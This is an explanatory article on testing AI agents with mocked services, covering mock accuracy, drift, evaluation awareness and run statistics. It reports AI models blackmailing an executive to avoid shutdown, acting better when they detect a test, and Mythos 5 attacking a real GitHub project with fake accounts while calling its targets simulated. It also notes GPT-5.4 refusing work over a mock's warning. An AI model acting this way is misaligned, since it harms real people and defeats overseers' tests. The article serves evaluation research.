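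With full instructions, agents completed 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model and the software that ran it. With no instructions about the services, each of the six models completed at most 8% on OpenClaw, an agent framework that works with models from several companies. They rarely did anything unsafe in that setting, apparently because they couldn't do much. Agents succeeded 23 percentage points less often on tasks that involved several services than on tasks with one, and they acted unsafely about 10 points more often.

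Models that completed more tasks weren't safer. On OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 63%, and took unsafe actions in 23% of the runs designed to elicit them. GPT-5.4 completed 53% of tasks and took unsafe actions in 7% of such runs, the lowest rate of the six models.

Some of GPT-5.4's apparent caution came from the mocks, even though their replies had been through hundreds of tests. The mocks returned a warning that read "Authentication is disabled," and GPT-5.4 refused to continue because of it in 39 runs across 21 tasks. A real Gmail account would presumably never return that message. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these refusals account for part of the low unsafe rate. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same model got the same warning and carried on. It completed 59% of the tasks and acted unsafely in 10% of the safety runs, although the margins of error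 are much wider than the gaps between the two sets of figures.

In ClawsBench, Li and colleagues write that they can't confirm that simpler mocks would have produced different scores. To find out, somebody would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with the 11 classes of bug put back in. For now, the case for detailed checking rests on individual examples, such as the authentication warning and the double refund.

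### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has tested how well simulation predicts a model's behaviour after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method, called deployment simulation. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished unfinished work. The rate of each kind is the forecast, which the researchers compare with the rate the same graders find in the new model's real conversations after release.

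OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for the other models were retrospective. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 15 per 100,000 would typically correspond to a real rate of about 10 or 22.

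The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, in which the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 right. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, about what chance would give.

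The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so assuming no change from that model would have given a much better forecast than the simulation did.

An error like this could come from the sample of conversations, because people may use a new model differently, or from the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The model and conversations then matched those in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the environment. They measured the effect of the sample by comparing that run with one in which GPT-5.4 continued the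 older GPT-5.2 conversations.

The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Since the two factors multiply, the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error.

This is some of the best available evidence that an imperfect simulation can badly distort a safety measurement, but it is weaker evidence about mocks in particular. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT users, which they have since corrected. Poorly simulated tools may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't measure how much. For a shop, the lesson is to test the agent with the same model version, settings and surrounding code it will have at release, because even an excellent mock can't compensate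 for testing a different agent.

### Simulated tools that look real

An agent's coding session is harder to simulate than a chat because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tools' responses and studied how much information the model needed to make them convincing.

They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had carried out the originals, GPT-5.5 attempted the same work again, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator could draw on four sources:

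- the original record of the task, so that a repeated call could get the same answer, including any error that had occurred at the time;
- the project's files as they stood on the day, in a container where the simulator could run commands that didn't need the network;
- a searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other tasks;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers gave another copy of GPT-5.4, the discriminator, a real and a simulated version of the end of a task in random order and asked it to pick the real one. The realism score is the percentage of pairs in which it wrongly picked the simulated version, so guessing would give 50%. The score was 11.6% without the extra sources and 49.5% with all four. Each source that they tested on its own also raised the score.

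The large improvement from 11.6% shows that a simulator works much better with real records than with only a description of the tools. But the final score doesn't show that the simulated tools gave correct replies, because the discriminator assesses whether a transcript looks real, and a wrong reply can look real. Suppose two transcripts both contain a retried refund, followed by a lookup that returns 4000 in one and 8000 in the other. Stripe could return either amount, depending on whether the two refund requests carried the same key. Identifying the wrong one would require knowing whether the keys matched and calculating the balance.

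A simulation can also score close to 50% despite rare but obvious errors. If 1% of the simulated transcripts contained an error that the discriminator always caught, and it guessed on the rest, it would pick the simulated version as the real one in half of the remaining 99%, giving a score of 49.5%. Even an error this rare could matter for a refund agent.

Another reason for caution is that the discriminator and the simulator were the same model, so they may have shared some blind spots. The researchers also adjusted the instructions for both over eight rounds, which makes the discriminator a stricter test but may have fitted the simulator to that test in particular. The original record of a task also helps less when the new model takes a different route from the old one. Developers most need accurate replies in those runs, because the purpose of the test is to find new behaviour.

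A low score wouldn't prove that a mock was inadequate, either. A discriminator could reliably spot a mock of Stripe by its repetitive customer names, even if every balance was right. (Whether the agent would notice them too is a separate problem.)

Comparing what the agent does in the mock and in the real service is more informative. Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with simulated tools on its own past tasks and measured how often it misbehaved. The rates were similar to those in the real records, though OpenAI says they were only "just about" within the margin of error. This was probably the easiest case for the simulator, because a model repeating its own work is likely to make many of the same calls. A shop could run a similar test by putting the agent through the same 50 scenarios on its mock and in Stripe's test mode, then comparing the refunds. If the amounts differ, the developer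 should look for the cause in the mock before blaming the agent.

### When the real service changes

A mock represents a service as it was on a particular date, and engineers call the growing gap between the mock and the live service "drift". Li and colleagues recorded the services' real replies between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of testing the agents, so their mocks were about as current as mocks can be. Anyone who uses the same mocks a year later will be testing against the Gmail of March 2026.

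Drift is hard to notice because it doesn't make any test fail. If Stripe renamed `amount_refunded`, the mock would keep returning the old name and the shop's code would keep reading it. The tests would still pass, and the error would appear only at the first live refund. Changes in behaviour can be even harder to spot. Version 2 of Stripe's API, for example, keeps idempotency keys for 30 days and has different rules for returning saved results. If the shop moved one of its tools to version 2 and left the mock on the old rules, the mock might return all the right field names but respond incorrectly to a retry.

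A contract test checks for drift by sending known requests to the real service and confirming that the replies still fit the description the mock relies on. Microcks, the open-source mock server that Elestio hosts, builds its mocks from the examples in an API's specification. It can also send those examples to the real API and check the replies against the specification, which would catch a renamed field. By default, it can reload the specification every two hours, though the schedule can be changed. Reloading keeps the mock consistent with the specification, but finding out whether the specification itself is out of date requires a test against the real service.

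A specification usually doesn't describe how one request affects the next. To test the rules that matter for the double refund, the developer needs a sequence of requests with expected results:

```
1. Create and confirm a payment of 12000
2. Refund 4000 with key A         -> a new refund
3. Refund 4000 with key A again   -> the same refund, with the same ID
4. Look up the charge             -> amount_refunded is 4000
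5. Refund 5000 with key A         -> an error
6. Refund 4000 with key B         -> a second refund
7. Look up the charge             -> amount_refunded is 8000
```

Steps 2 and 3 reproduce the lost reply without needing a fault at Stripe, because the server receives the same request twice with the same key whether or not the client read the first reply. The script should run in Stripe's test mode and then on the mock. IDs and dates will differ, so the script should compare only the values that could affect the agent or its score.

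The sequence takes a few seconds, so the developer can run it every night and before each round of agent tests. If a step fails only on Stripe, the developer should update the mock, check whether the shop's code relies on the old behaviour, and repeat any agent tests that involved that behaviour, because the earlier passes no longer apply to the current service.

Some behaviour is difficult to check in this way. A developer can't make Stripe return a 500 error after issuing a refund or carry out a request two minutes late, and shouldn't flood it with requests to find the rate limit. In these cases, the mock has to follow the documentation and whatever the shop has seen happen. OpenAI's simulator became more realistic when it could consult real replies from past tasks, and a shop that already issues refunds through Stripe probably has a few real errors in its logs. With customers' details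 removed, those errors would be better models for the mock than invented ones.

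## How an agent can recognise the simulation, and whether it then acts differently

An agent may recognise a mock even when every balance is correct. If the refund agent works out that no customer will receive the $40, it may act more carefully than it would in the shop because it expects to be graded, or less carefully because its actions don't seem to matter. In both cases, the developer learns how the agent behaves in a simulation but still doesn't know how it will handle real refunds.

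Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. There is good evidence that models can recognise many tests. How their behaviour then changes is less certain, and hardly any of the evidence comes from mocked APIs.

### Clues from the mock and clues from the scenario

If a clue would disappear when the agent was given the same task on the live Stripe service, it came from the mock, its data or the network settings around it. Otherwise, it came from the scenario.

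| Clue | How it looks in the refund test | Can an agent limited to fixed tools see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private address | `api.stripe.com` leads to 127.0.0.1 | Only if an error message includes it |
| Unfamiliar certificate issuer | The certificate for Stripe's hostname names mitmproxy as its issuer | Only if an error message includes it |
| Test-key prefix | The key begins `sk_test_` | Only if the key is in its instructions or a tool's output |
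| Field marking test data | The charge has `livemode` set to false | Yes, if the tool passes on the whole reply |
| Empty history | The shop has one customer and one charge, both a few minutes old | Yes, as soon as it lists them |
| Instant reply | A refund takes two milliseconds | Probably not, unless the output has timestamps |
| Contrived task | A customer asks for a refund and mentions in passing that the card belongs to someone else | Yes |

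Of these clues, only the contrived task comes from the scenario. An agent that writes its own commands can see far more of the other clues than an agent with fixed tools. One verbose curl command prints both the address and the certificate's issuer, and listing the environment variables shows that `HTTPS_PROXY` is set. But an agent processing a refund, for example, often has no reason to run these commands.

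None of these clues is conclusive. Many companies send their staff's traffic through a proxy with a private certificate authority, and a new shop has an empty history. But clues add up. If a model initially gives a 10% chance that a job is a test, a clue five times as common in tests as in real work should raise that to 36%, and a second, independent and equally strong clue should raise it to 74%. Models may not reason this neatly, and a mock's clues tend to occur together, but the arithmetic shows why a stray field that means little by itself can matter a lot when the request also looks staged.

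A model sometimes also starts to suspect that it is in a test when a tool returns an error for no obvious reason, or when a file has changed since the model last read it. This happens in real use as well.

Clues from the mock are easier to fix because the developer controls its code. Clues from the scenario are harder to fix because the developer wants to watch the agent in a situation that rarely arises, and so has to arrange it. For example, a real fraudster might exchange several routine messages with a shop before asking for anything, whereas an invented one tends to make the whole request in a single message, to a shop whose refund policy lacks the very rule the agent needs.

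### Three ways to measure recognition

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models how likely each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts was to be a test. The samples came from 61 datasets and included both tests and real use. The main score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on chats. These models are now well out of date, so the figures are best read as an early sign that models had this ability.

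Asking a model whether its environment is simulated measures whether it can tell, which is different from whether it noticed during the task. Asking the agent halfway through a refund may also plant the idea. To avoid this, a researcher can show the finished transcript to a fresh copy of the model. Even then, the answer may depend on who the model thinks will read it. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its attack on the PyPI package registry, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

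The second method is to read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Another model usually reads it and flags any passage about being in a test. This shows what came up during the run, but only if the agent wrote it down, and Anthropic warns that models don't always put all their thinking into words. Developers outside the AI companies may also get only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

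Probing the model's internal activity doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In a simple version of the method, researchers record the activations *h* for many known tests and many real tasks, then take the difference between the averages:

*v* = mean(*h* in tests) − mean(*h* in real tasks)

For a new transcript, a high score *v* · *h* means that the activations resemble those from the tests. But *v* captures any difference between the two sets, so if most of the tests were exam questions, the probe may only be detecting exam questions. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that uses a model through an API doesn't have. Anthropic has that access to Mythos 5, and the model's activations suggested that its statements about its surroundings were sometimes more confident than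 its internal state, but Anthropic describes this evidence as weak.

### Real conversations compared with tests

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also measured how recognisable their simulated deployment, described earlier, was. They compared three sets of material: real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, simulated ones in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply to a real conversation, and traditional tests.

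A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each finished transcript as real use or a test. One monitor checked the chain of thought for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. Another checked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader will check. A refund agent that apologised because it expected a grader to reward apologies would be metagaming, even if it never wrote that it was in a test.

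| Source of transcript | Classified as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating to get a high score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
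| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

In the scheming tests, the recognition rate depended heavily on how it was measured. The separate copy identified nearly all of them as tests, but the model under test wrote that it was being tested in only about a quarter of runs. In the rest, it may have noticed without writing it down, or may not have noticed. The zeros for SWE-Bench and AIME mean little because neither is an alignment test.

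The separate copy seems to have recognised most of the tests by their format. Its reasoning mentioned exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called `solution.py`. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was usually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Simulated deployment closely resembled real use because it used real conversations, which had none of the clues an invented scenario can contain. This is encouraging for a shop that can build its tests from past customer messages. But the conversations excluded API traffic, and the comparison covered only single replies in ChatGPT, so the results don't show how often an agent would recognise a redirected payment service over dozens of calls.

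Williams and colleagues found signs of evaluation awareness in 2.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 in ordinary use, compared with 10.3 for the earlier GPT-5.2. Their simulation had forecast 2.7 for GPT-5.4.

Agents don't always recognise a simulation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests in which none of the models could reliably distinguish the test transcripts from real deployment data. The paper still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. A model that can't reliably tell the two kinds of transcript apart may still suspect, during a particular run, that it is being tested.

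### Better behaviour in front of an audience

The best-known evidence that an agent acts differently when it recognises a simulation comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test.

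That is a large difference, but it is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which runs the model believed were real. Reasoning that led towards blackmail may also have made the model more likely to call the situation real, or some third feature of the reasoning may have influenced both. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers would have to vary recognition while keeping everything else the same.

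Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report causal evidence of this kind in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*. They studied covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or withholds information. Models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being in an alignment test.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) went further in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, by building a model whose response to tests they knew in advance. They trained it to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it was in an evaluation and to leave them out in real use. The question was whether they could make the model act as it would in real use while the signs of a test were still in front of it. They used a technique called steering, which changes the activations while the model is working. In simplified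 form, it subtracts some multiple of the test direction:

*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

Here *α* sets the strength of the change. The steered model wrote code as if it were in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of an evaluation. The researchers had derived the direction from the original model, before training it to behave differently. This makes the method more useful, because nobody can check the answer against a version of a commercial model from before it learned to recognise tests. But type hints are harmless, and the researchers had trained the link between recognition and behaviour into the model themselves. The result shows that steering can undo such a link, but it is little evidence of how strong the link is in ordinary models.

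Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the model's system card (2025), suppressing internal representations related to recognising tests sometimes made misbehaviour more frequent. These experiments make it likely that some models behave better when they identify a situation as a test. They don't provide a figure that a shop could apply to a refund agent, because secret rule-breaking and blackmail are very different from skipping an identity check.

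### Real people taken for part of the test

An agent can also make the opposite error and take risks because it thinks nothing around it is real. The clearest record of this comes from AISI's July 2026 hacking test, mentioned earlier. The agents had to break into a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately left the internet open, so redirection did not fail.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), in the worst run Mythos 5 first tried the methods the exercise intended and failed. It then found that a machine on the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code,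 and wrongly attributed a stranger's project there to its target. It submitted malicious code to the project and, when the maintainer objected, used fake accounts to vouch for the code, but the maintainer refused it.

Herald Business reports that, in its recorded reasoning, the agent first considered that the entire internet might be simulated. It changed its mind after the sites it visited behaved as real ones would. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's new conclusion: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". During the attack, the agent noted that the consequences would be real, yet it apparently kept treating the project's developers as characters in the exercise.

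So an agent can suspect that some parts of its environment are simulated and still believe that others are real. The agent seems to have thought that the website was real and the people on it were not. A refund agent could likewise accept that it was connected to the real Stripe but decide that a customer with an odd name and no order history was a test account.

AISI described its evidence about what the agent believed as "a mixed picture" and could not say when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent's deception doesn't settle this, because its plan to space out fake comments so that they would look independent makes sense whether the maintainer is real or simulated. Willison also reproduces an excerpt from AISI's technical report in which the reasoning is labelled as a summary, so the wording may not be the model's own.

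### Whether belief in a simulation caused the attacks

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the developers were simulated, convincing it that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic and AISI each tested this by returning the model to a point in a recorded run, or in a replica of that run, and changing the information it saw. Anthropic had already done the same with the PyPI attack and with the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company.

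Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* and AISI's own investigation both came out on 23 October 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the AISI experiments, and The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* gives further details.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Result |
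|---|---|---|
| PyPI attack, Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Made it clearer that the surroundings were real | More talk of possible harm, but little change in actions until the evidence was unambiguous |
| Attack on a company, Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Added signs that nobody had authorised the attack | Significantly fewer attacks |
| GitHub attack, before it began (Anthropic, reported by Infobae) | Added a warning to the model's notes that its actions could harm real people | Attacks fell from 83% of replays to 13% |
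| GitHub attack, already under way (Anthropic, reported by Infobae) | Inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real | The model stopped in 5% of replays, up from 2% |
| Replica of the GitHub attack (AISI, reported by The Indian Express) | Stated that the target was a real person unconnected with the test | No fall in the attack rate |

Better evidence that the target was real mostly did not stop the model. Its statements that everything was simulated seem to have been more a justification for continuing the attacks than their cause. Other findings fit this reading. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from the PyPI attack, without the rest of the run. The copies were much more likely to take those results as signs of a real system than the agent had been during its task. The agent had also sometimes responded to signs of the real internet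 by noting that its next step would work whether or not the system was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express, its faulty arguments about whether the targets were real always favoured the conclusion that they were simulated. If the model had been honestly confused, it would presumably have made some faulty arguments that they were real.

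The two GitHub experiments seem to conflict, since a warning sharply reduced the attacks in Anthropic's replays but AISI's made no difference. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's edit warned of harm, so it may have worked by making the model think about consequences, whatever it believed about the developers. Timing is another possible explanation, because AISI put its statement into a summary of the agent's actions so far, and Anthropic found that the model became very hard to stop once it had taken several steps, an effect Anthropic calls "momentum". Infobae reports that the model's own progress notes helped persuade it that the plan was sound.

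Mythos 5 also seems to be an extreme case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays from the same point, while three other models each did so in 0% to 13%. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar reasoning in models from other companies.

Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing the internet it had reached, decided that it was on a complete replica, and then attacked a target. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real, so it looks more like an agent whose belief controlled its behaviour. However, the model carried on attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns of the episode, so stopping may have been luck.

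The replays are themselves simulations, so a model that says the developers in a replay are simulated is right, even if its reasons are bad. This makes the newer models' results hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took one about 30% of the time. Whenever the two newer models took such an action, they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated.

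If the newer models only act like this when they correctly recognise a simulation, the rate on real systems would be lower than that 30%. It could be higher if they also recognised the test in the other 70% of runs and behaved because they expected somebody to be checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of the evaluation. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but the models may have recognised that test too.

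Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. For a refund agent, I think this advice is right in most cases, because an agent can be wrong about where it is. An agent that skips the identity check whenever a customer looks fake will also skip it for some real customers. The advice may still be unfair to a model that has correctly spotted a mock and believes its actions there are harmless.

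### Removing the clues

The most direct remedy is to make the mock harder to recognise. A developer who writes the mock can set `livemode` to true, give the fake key a live key's prefix, add a realistic delay to each reply, and fill the account with a few months of customers and charges. Stripe's own test mode sets `livemode` to false, though a proxy could rewrite the field before the reply reaches the agent. For an agent with fixed tools, these changes probably remove most of the clues that come from the mock. If the agent can inspect its own network settings, the developer also needs a transparent proxy outside the agent's container, and even then the agent can see who issued the certificate.

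Removing the obvious clues may leave only the subtle ones. If the agent writes in its reasoning that `livemode` is false, the developer learns that it has noticed. But the agent may also respond to a vague sense that the customer records are too tidy, without ever mentioning it. A mock that looks exactly like the live service can also fool the developer's colleagues, who might mistake simulated refunds for real ones or, worse, real refunds for simulated ones. The proxy's log is a good place for a clear label, since the agent can't read it.

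Giving the mocks realistic delays and certificates does not help if the task itself is contrived, because the agent may recognise the test from the first customer message.

### Building the test from real records

Real records help reduce both kinds of clue. A shop can take past customer conversations, replace the names and card details, load the matching orders into its mocks, and let the agent handle the requests again. The history is then as long and untidy as it would be in live use.

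A new business has no records of its own, and records from elsewhere are less useful. Williams and colleagues tried their method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. The older data still gave a rough idea of which problems would be common.

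Privacy is a more serious objection. The records go to the company that runs the model and into the mock's logs, so removing customers' details has to work every time. Removing them can also give the agent a new clue, because an inbox full of customers called "[NAME]" is obviously artificial. Invented names are better, as long as each customer keeps the same name in every service.

Ordinary records also contain few of the situations that worry developers most. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. A shop's 2,000 past refunds may include no fraud. As a compromise, developers can change one fact in a real request, such as who owns the card. This keeps most of the original's untidiness, although the changed fact may stand out.

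### Running the same test with and without clues

A developer can measure the effect of a clue with a paired experiment, running the same refund scenarios on two versions of the mock that differ only in whether `livemode` is set to false or true. If the agent skips the identity check more often in one version, the `livemode` value is the likely reason.

Such an experiment needs a lot of runs. A common rule of thumb for the number in each version is

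*n* ≈ 16 *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average failure rate and *d* is the difference the developer wants to detect. To tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 200 runs of each version. To tell 1% from 2% takes about 2,400. The rule assumes independent runs, so repeating a few scenarios many times gives less information than the total suggests.

If the customer's message is so contrived that the agent recognises both versions as tests, adding `livemode` changes nothing, and the developer may wrongly conclude that recognition doesn't matter. The developer can check for this by showing transcripts of both versions to a fresh copy of the model, with the `livemode` field hidden, and asking which look like tests.

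A clue can also change an agent's behaviour without making it suspect a test. This may have happened in ClawsBench, where a warning about disabled authentication made GPT-5.4 refuse to continue. The model may have sensibly declined to use a mail server without security, or it may have recognised a mock. This is one of the few recorded cases in which a mocked API's appearance changed what an agent did, and it doesn't show which explanation is right.

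The wider evidence on API mocks also leaves open whether recognising the simulation changes what an agent does. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) tested agents with 473 popular skills, many of which call outside services, and replaced every tool with a simulated one. It searched for harmless-looking changes to an agent's settings that would lead the agent to do something damaging, such as turning a speaker up to an unsafe volume, and succeeded for 39.2% of the 1,590 damaging actions it tried. These figures count actions, and an agent that suspected the speaker wasn't real might have been either more or less willing to turn it up. The experiments that do manipulate whether an agent recognises a simulation use coding tasks, hacking exercises and tests for scheming. A paired test on a mocked payment or email service would take fewer resources, but there doesn't seem to be a published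 one.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering acts on the model's response to clues that it is in a simulation, so testers don't need to find every clue. A laboratory about to release a model can run its tests with and without steering. If the model misbehaves more with steering, it probably behaved better in the unsteered tests partly because it recognised the simulation.

Steering can also have side effects, because the direction that separates tests from real tasks may carry other information, such as how formal the text is or how dangerous the request seems. Subtracting it could make the model less cautious in general, and researchers would mistake this for how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Steering by random directions of the same size is a useful control, since a change that they also produce has nothing to do with recognition. A steered model also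 differs slightly from the model that customers will get.

Most teams can't change a model's activations, because companies that rent out models through an API don't usually allow it. A team could do so with an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, but the results would apply only to that model.

### Telling the agent that the service is simulated

The developer could instead tell the agent the truth, with an instruction such as "The payment service is simulated. Act exactly as you would with real customers." This is honest and easy, and it removes the variation caused by the agent noticing the simulation in some runs but not others. It works well for testing skill, because an agent that can't find the right charge or convert dollars to cents will probably fail whether or not it knows the money isn't real.

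The instruction works badly for testing restraint. An agent can follow it by doing what it thinks a careful agent would do, which may be better than its usual behaviour. It can also ignore the instruction's second sentence and treat the first as permission. Either way, the developer has tested the agent with an instruction it won't have after release.

Telling the agent that it is in a simulation is also unsafe if any live connection remains. In the misconfigured tests described earlier, some Claude models that had been told this dismissed signs that they were on the real internet, and Business Standard reports that an OpenAI model mistook a real website for part of the exercise. AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is especially important for an agent that has been told nothing is real.

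The developer can instead tell the agent to treat every customer and payment as real, even if they look like a test, and keep that instruction after release. Nobody then has to lie to the agent about what is real. The instruction should also state what the agent is authorised to do, since Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had signs that the attack was unauthorised. The experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that some models would find a way round such wording. The developer can test for this by putting an obviously fake customer in the mock and seeing whether the agent still asks for proof of identity.

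## What a pass in simulation shows, and how live access follows

Suppose a test run ends with $40 refunded to the right customer. The mock's final records are correct, but the agent may never have checked who the customer was. It may also have tried to refund a stranger's payment first, and received an error only because that payment had already been refunded in full. A developer who looks only at the final records would pass the agent either way.

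### What to score

The final state should contain the right refund on the right charge and no other changes. It's easy to forget to check for other changes, but a test that looks only for the $40 refund will pass even if the agent also deleted the customer's address. The log of attempted calls shows actions that don't appear in the final state, including requests that the mock refused.

The developer should also write a list of forbidden actions before the first run. For the refund agent, the list might include refunding anyone who hasn't proved their identity, refunding more than the item cost, and sending order details to an address that isn't on the order. Any of these actions fails the run, even if the customer gets the right amount.

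In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often agents broke rules or made false statements in runs that were scored as successes based on their outcome. They ran three models, including GPT-5, on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A language model then checked the successful runs and found violations in 27% to 78% of them, depending on the set of runs.

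Some violations hardly matter to a customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar check on 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. All 58 had perfect scores, but the agent had broken at least one rule in 48 of them. One common violation was sending text and a tool call in the same message, which usually makes no difference to the outcome. If the developer counts every breach equally, the serious ones are hard to find, so it's better to count forbidden actions separately from breaches of style rules.

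Code can check amounts and calls, but it can't reliably judge whether a refusal was reasonable or a message misleading. In the Dialpad benchmark, Laskar and colleagues used code to check that the agent had called the required tools and finished the conversation. One small model, Ministral-8B, passed these checks in 86.8% of runs, but five language models acting as judges passed it in 10.8% on average. The judges also disagreed. The strictest passed GPT-5.4 in 33.8% of runs and the most lenient in 58.6%. It therefore makes sense to use code where it can do the job and to have a person read a sample of the judges' verdicts.

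### How many clean runs are enough

A language model can handle a request correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5 four times on each of τ-bench's shop tasks. It succeeded in 79% of runs, but it succeeded all four times on only 58% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 39% (0.79⁴). It was higher because failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

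If the agent takes a forbidden action in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would be clean. *R-BED* (2026) lists 29 clean runs to get the bound below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. For a shop that issues 2,000 refunds a year, a rate of 0.3% would mean about six forbidden refunds, though the true number may be zero.

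When a side effect doesn't appear in a trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were. The same question applies to tests of agents, because a scoring program that can't detect a skipped identity check will report 1,000 clean runs for an agent that skips it every time.

The bound also assumes that the test requests resemble those the agent will get after release, and that the runs are independent. In Microsoft's example, each model runs 50 scenarios five times each. If all 250 runs are clean, the rule gives a bound of 1.2%. But if the result depends almost entirely on the scenario, there are only about 50 independent observations, and the bound is closer to 6%. Once each scenario has had a few repetitions, adding new scenarios is more useful than repeating old ones.

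Repeating a whole session until it passes makes the bound meaningless. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of getting through a session of 299 runs without a failure. A developer who makes a trivial edit to the prompt after each failed session and tries again has about an even chance of getting a clean session within 14 attempts. After a real fix, the count should restart at zero, preferably with scenarios the developer didn't use while working on the fix.

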